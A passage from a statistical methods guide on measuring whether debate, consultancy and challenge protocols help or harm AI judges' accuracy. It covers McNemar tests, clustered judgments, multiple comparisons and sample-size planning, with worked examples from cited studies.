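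Giving in at random also differs from ordinary variation in a judge's answers, which produces as many gains as losses on average. Li and colleagues measured something close to this variation when they asked AI judges whether one sentence follows from another, then asked again with the answer options reordered.

| Task | Average accuracy | Answers changed | Right before | Wrong before, then right | Wrong both times |
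|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66% | 1,524 | 701 (46%) | about 699 | about 124 |
| SNLI | 81% | 1,127 | 549 (49%) | about 525 | about 53 |

If every answer had been equally likely to change, 66% and 81% of the changed answers would have been right beforehand. Instead the changes concentrated on wrong answers, and gains and losses almost cancelled. (Some of these answers might have changed without any reordering, and the study can't separate the two causes.)

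If a judge answers afresh, about half of its changes would be for the worse, compared with 80% for an 80%-accurate judge that gives in at random. The Meta figures are above the first benchmark, which is decent evidence that the challenges did harm. They may also be above the second, but that depends on the starting accuracy, which a table of the four counts would show.

### The exact McNemar test

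The McNemar test treats each changed answer as a coin toss, equally likely to be a gain or a loss if the protocol has no effect on average accuracy. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, rewritten instructions corrected 12 of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers and spoiled 2. The chance of getting 2 or fewer heads in 14 tosses is:

(1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 2¹⁴ = 106 ÷ 16,384 = 0.0065

Doubling this, because 2 gains and 12 losses would have been just as surprising, gives p = 0.013.

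The calculation uses only the answers that changed. If all the changes are in the same direction, five give p = 0.0625 and six give p = 0.031, so an experiment needs at least six changed answers to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however many questions it has.

A non-significant result shows only that the test detected no imbalance between gains and losses, as with the consultancy judges on the technology questions. On 49 questions about the law of hearsay, new instructions corrected 8 of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers and made 9 of its right answers wrong. The p-value is 1, the highest possible, even though over a third of the answers changed.

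In the 200-question example, comparing the 28 gains with the 24 losses gives p = 0.68. To test for harm to known items, we should compare the protocol's losses with those in the second unaided run. The protocol lost 24 known items and the repeat lost 6. If no question went wrong in both, p = 0.0014, and any overlap would make p even smaller. The experiment therefore shows no detectable change in accuracy, but strong evidence that the protocol turns right answers into wrong ones.

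*Jagged Judges* makes a related mistake in the other direction. Of 60 combinations of dataset, rating scale and type of challenge, 3 had significantly more changes for the better than for the worse, and the paper says that challenges reduced accuracy in the other 57. But accuracy might have stayed level or improved slightly in a combination with no significant improvement.

A statistically significant improvement can also include losses. Lin and colleagues found that giving a model financial formulas for exam questions corrected hundreds of errors but overturned many right answers, for little or no net gain. They then trained a filter to decide when to supply the formulas. The filter supplied them for 404 of 5,088 new questions, and accuracy rose from 70.83% to 71.23% (p = .0446), a net gain of about 20 questions. If that p-value comes from a McNemar test, roughly 90 to 100 answers switched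 between right and wrong, including 35 to 40 losses. Those losses are less than 1% of all the questions but about 9% or 10% of those for which the model received formulas.

### Judgments that aren't independent

These intervals and p-values assume that each judgment is separate evidence. Usually it isn't. If 20 people supply the 160 known items, a few easily persuaded people could account for most of the losses. A standard approximation for the number of independent judgments that the data are worth is:

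effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

*n* is the number of judgments, *m* is the number per person and *r* is the correlation between outcomes for the same person. If each person judges 8 known items and the correlation is only 0.1, the 160 judgments give about as much information as 94 independent ones, so the interval for the loss rate widens from 10%–21% to 9%–24%.

Testing many AI judges on the same questions creates the same problem. Li and colleagues applied this formula to the errors of 32 judges and found that the judges were worth only about two independent votes. On MNLI, all 32 were wrong on the same 38 of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, we would expect far fewer than one such question. The changes a protocol causes might be less correlated than errors, but 32 models and 100 questions shouldn't be treated as 3,200 independent results.

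*Jagged Judges* reports that when a challenger gave a counterargument about a safety rating on a five-point scale, 61.2% of the changes in verdict were improvements (p < 0.001). But only 3.4% of verdicts had changed by the end of those conversations, which is about 31 of the 900 verdicts from nine judges on 100 items. With 31 changes, a 61% share gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the test probably counted some verdicts several times, perhaps once per turn.

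The remedy is to treat the person, the question or the run as the unit. An experimenter can calculate an interval by repeatedly resampling whole people, keeping all of each person's answers together. Mitra and Mahmud did something similar when they tested whether telling the rewriting model which answers it had changed would reduce churn. Churn was 3.1 answers per round with this feedback and 5.2 without it. They compared five whole runs with five others instead of pooling the answers, which gave p = 0.024. (The feedback didn't improve accuracy on new questions.)

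### Many comparisons

Twenty independent tests of protocols that do nothing have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Mitra and Mahmud report results for nine pairings of a model with a set of questions. Applied to their counts, the McNemar test gives p-values below 0.05 for two pairings, the one with 12 gains and 2 losses and another with 10 gains and no losses (p = 0.002). Multiplied by nine, these p-values become 0.12 and 0.018, so only the second stays below 0.05.

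Splitting the net change makes this problem worse because it replaces one test with two or three. An experimenter who mainly wants to know whether a protocol does harm should name excess loss on known items as the main test in advance and label the other tests exploratory.

### How many questions to use

If the protocol loses none of the *n* known items, the true loss rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n* (a one-sided 95% limit). Gemini 3 Flash kept all 184 of its right answers in the technology debates, which would put its loss rate below about 1.6%. But it judged each debate in two argument orders, and if each pair counts as one observation, the limit is about 3%.

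Detecting an excess over the second unaided run takes more. Let *L* be the share of items that change with the protocol and *N* the share that change in the unaided repeat. For an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 0.05 level:

items needed ≈ 7.85 × [*L*(1 − *L*) + *N*(1 − *N*)] ÷ (*L* − *N*)²

The table uses repeat rates close to those in the 200-question example, 4% for losses and 15% for gains:

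| Rate with the protocol | Items needed | Total questions if the judge is 50% accurate | Total questions if the judge is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss rate 6% | 1,860 known | 3,720 | 2,330 |
| Loss rate 9% | 380 known | 760 | 470 |
| Loss rate 14% | 125 known | 250 | 160 |
| Gain rate 25% | 250 unknown | 490 | 1,240 |
| Gain rate 35% | 70 unknown | 140 | 350 |

These numbers are somewhat too high if the same questions tend to change in both runs, and too low if the judgments are clustered. With 160 known and 40 unknown items, the smallest excess loss an experiment can reliably detect is about 9 points, and the smallest excess gain is about 27 points.

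An accurate judge gets few questions wrong alone, so a random sample must be large to include enough unknown items to measure the gain rate. Unaided answers from AI judges take less compute than debates. An experimenter could therefore run the judge unaided on several thousand questions, put 400 known and 250 unknown items through the protocol, and weight the loss and gain rates by the shares of known and unknown items in the full set. The second unaided run should cover the same 650 items.
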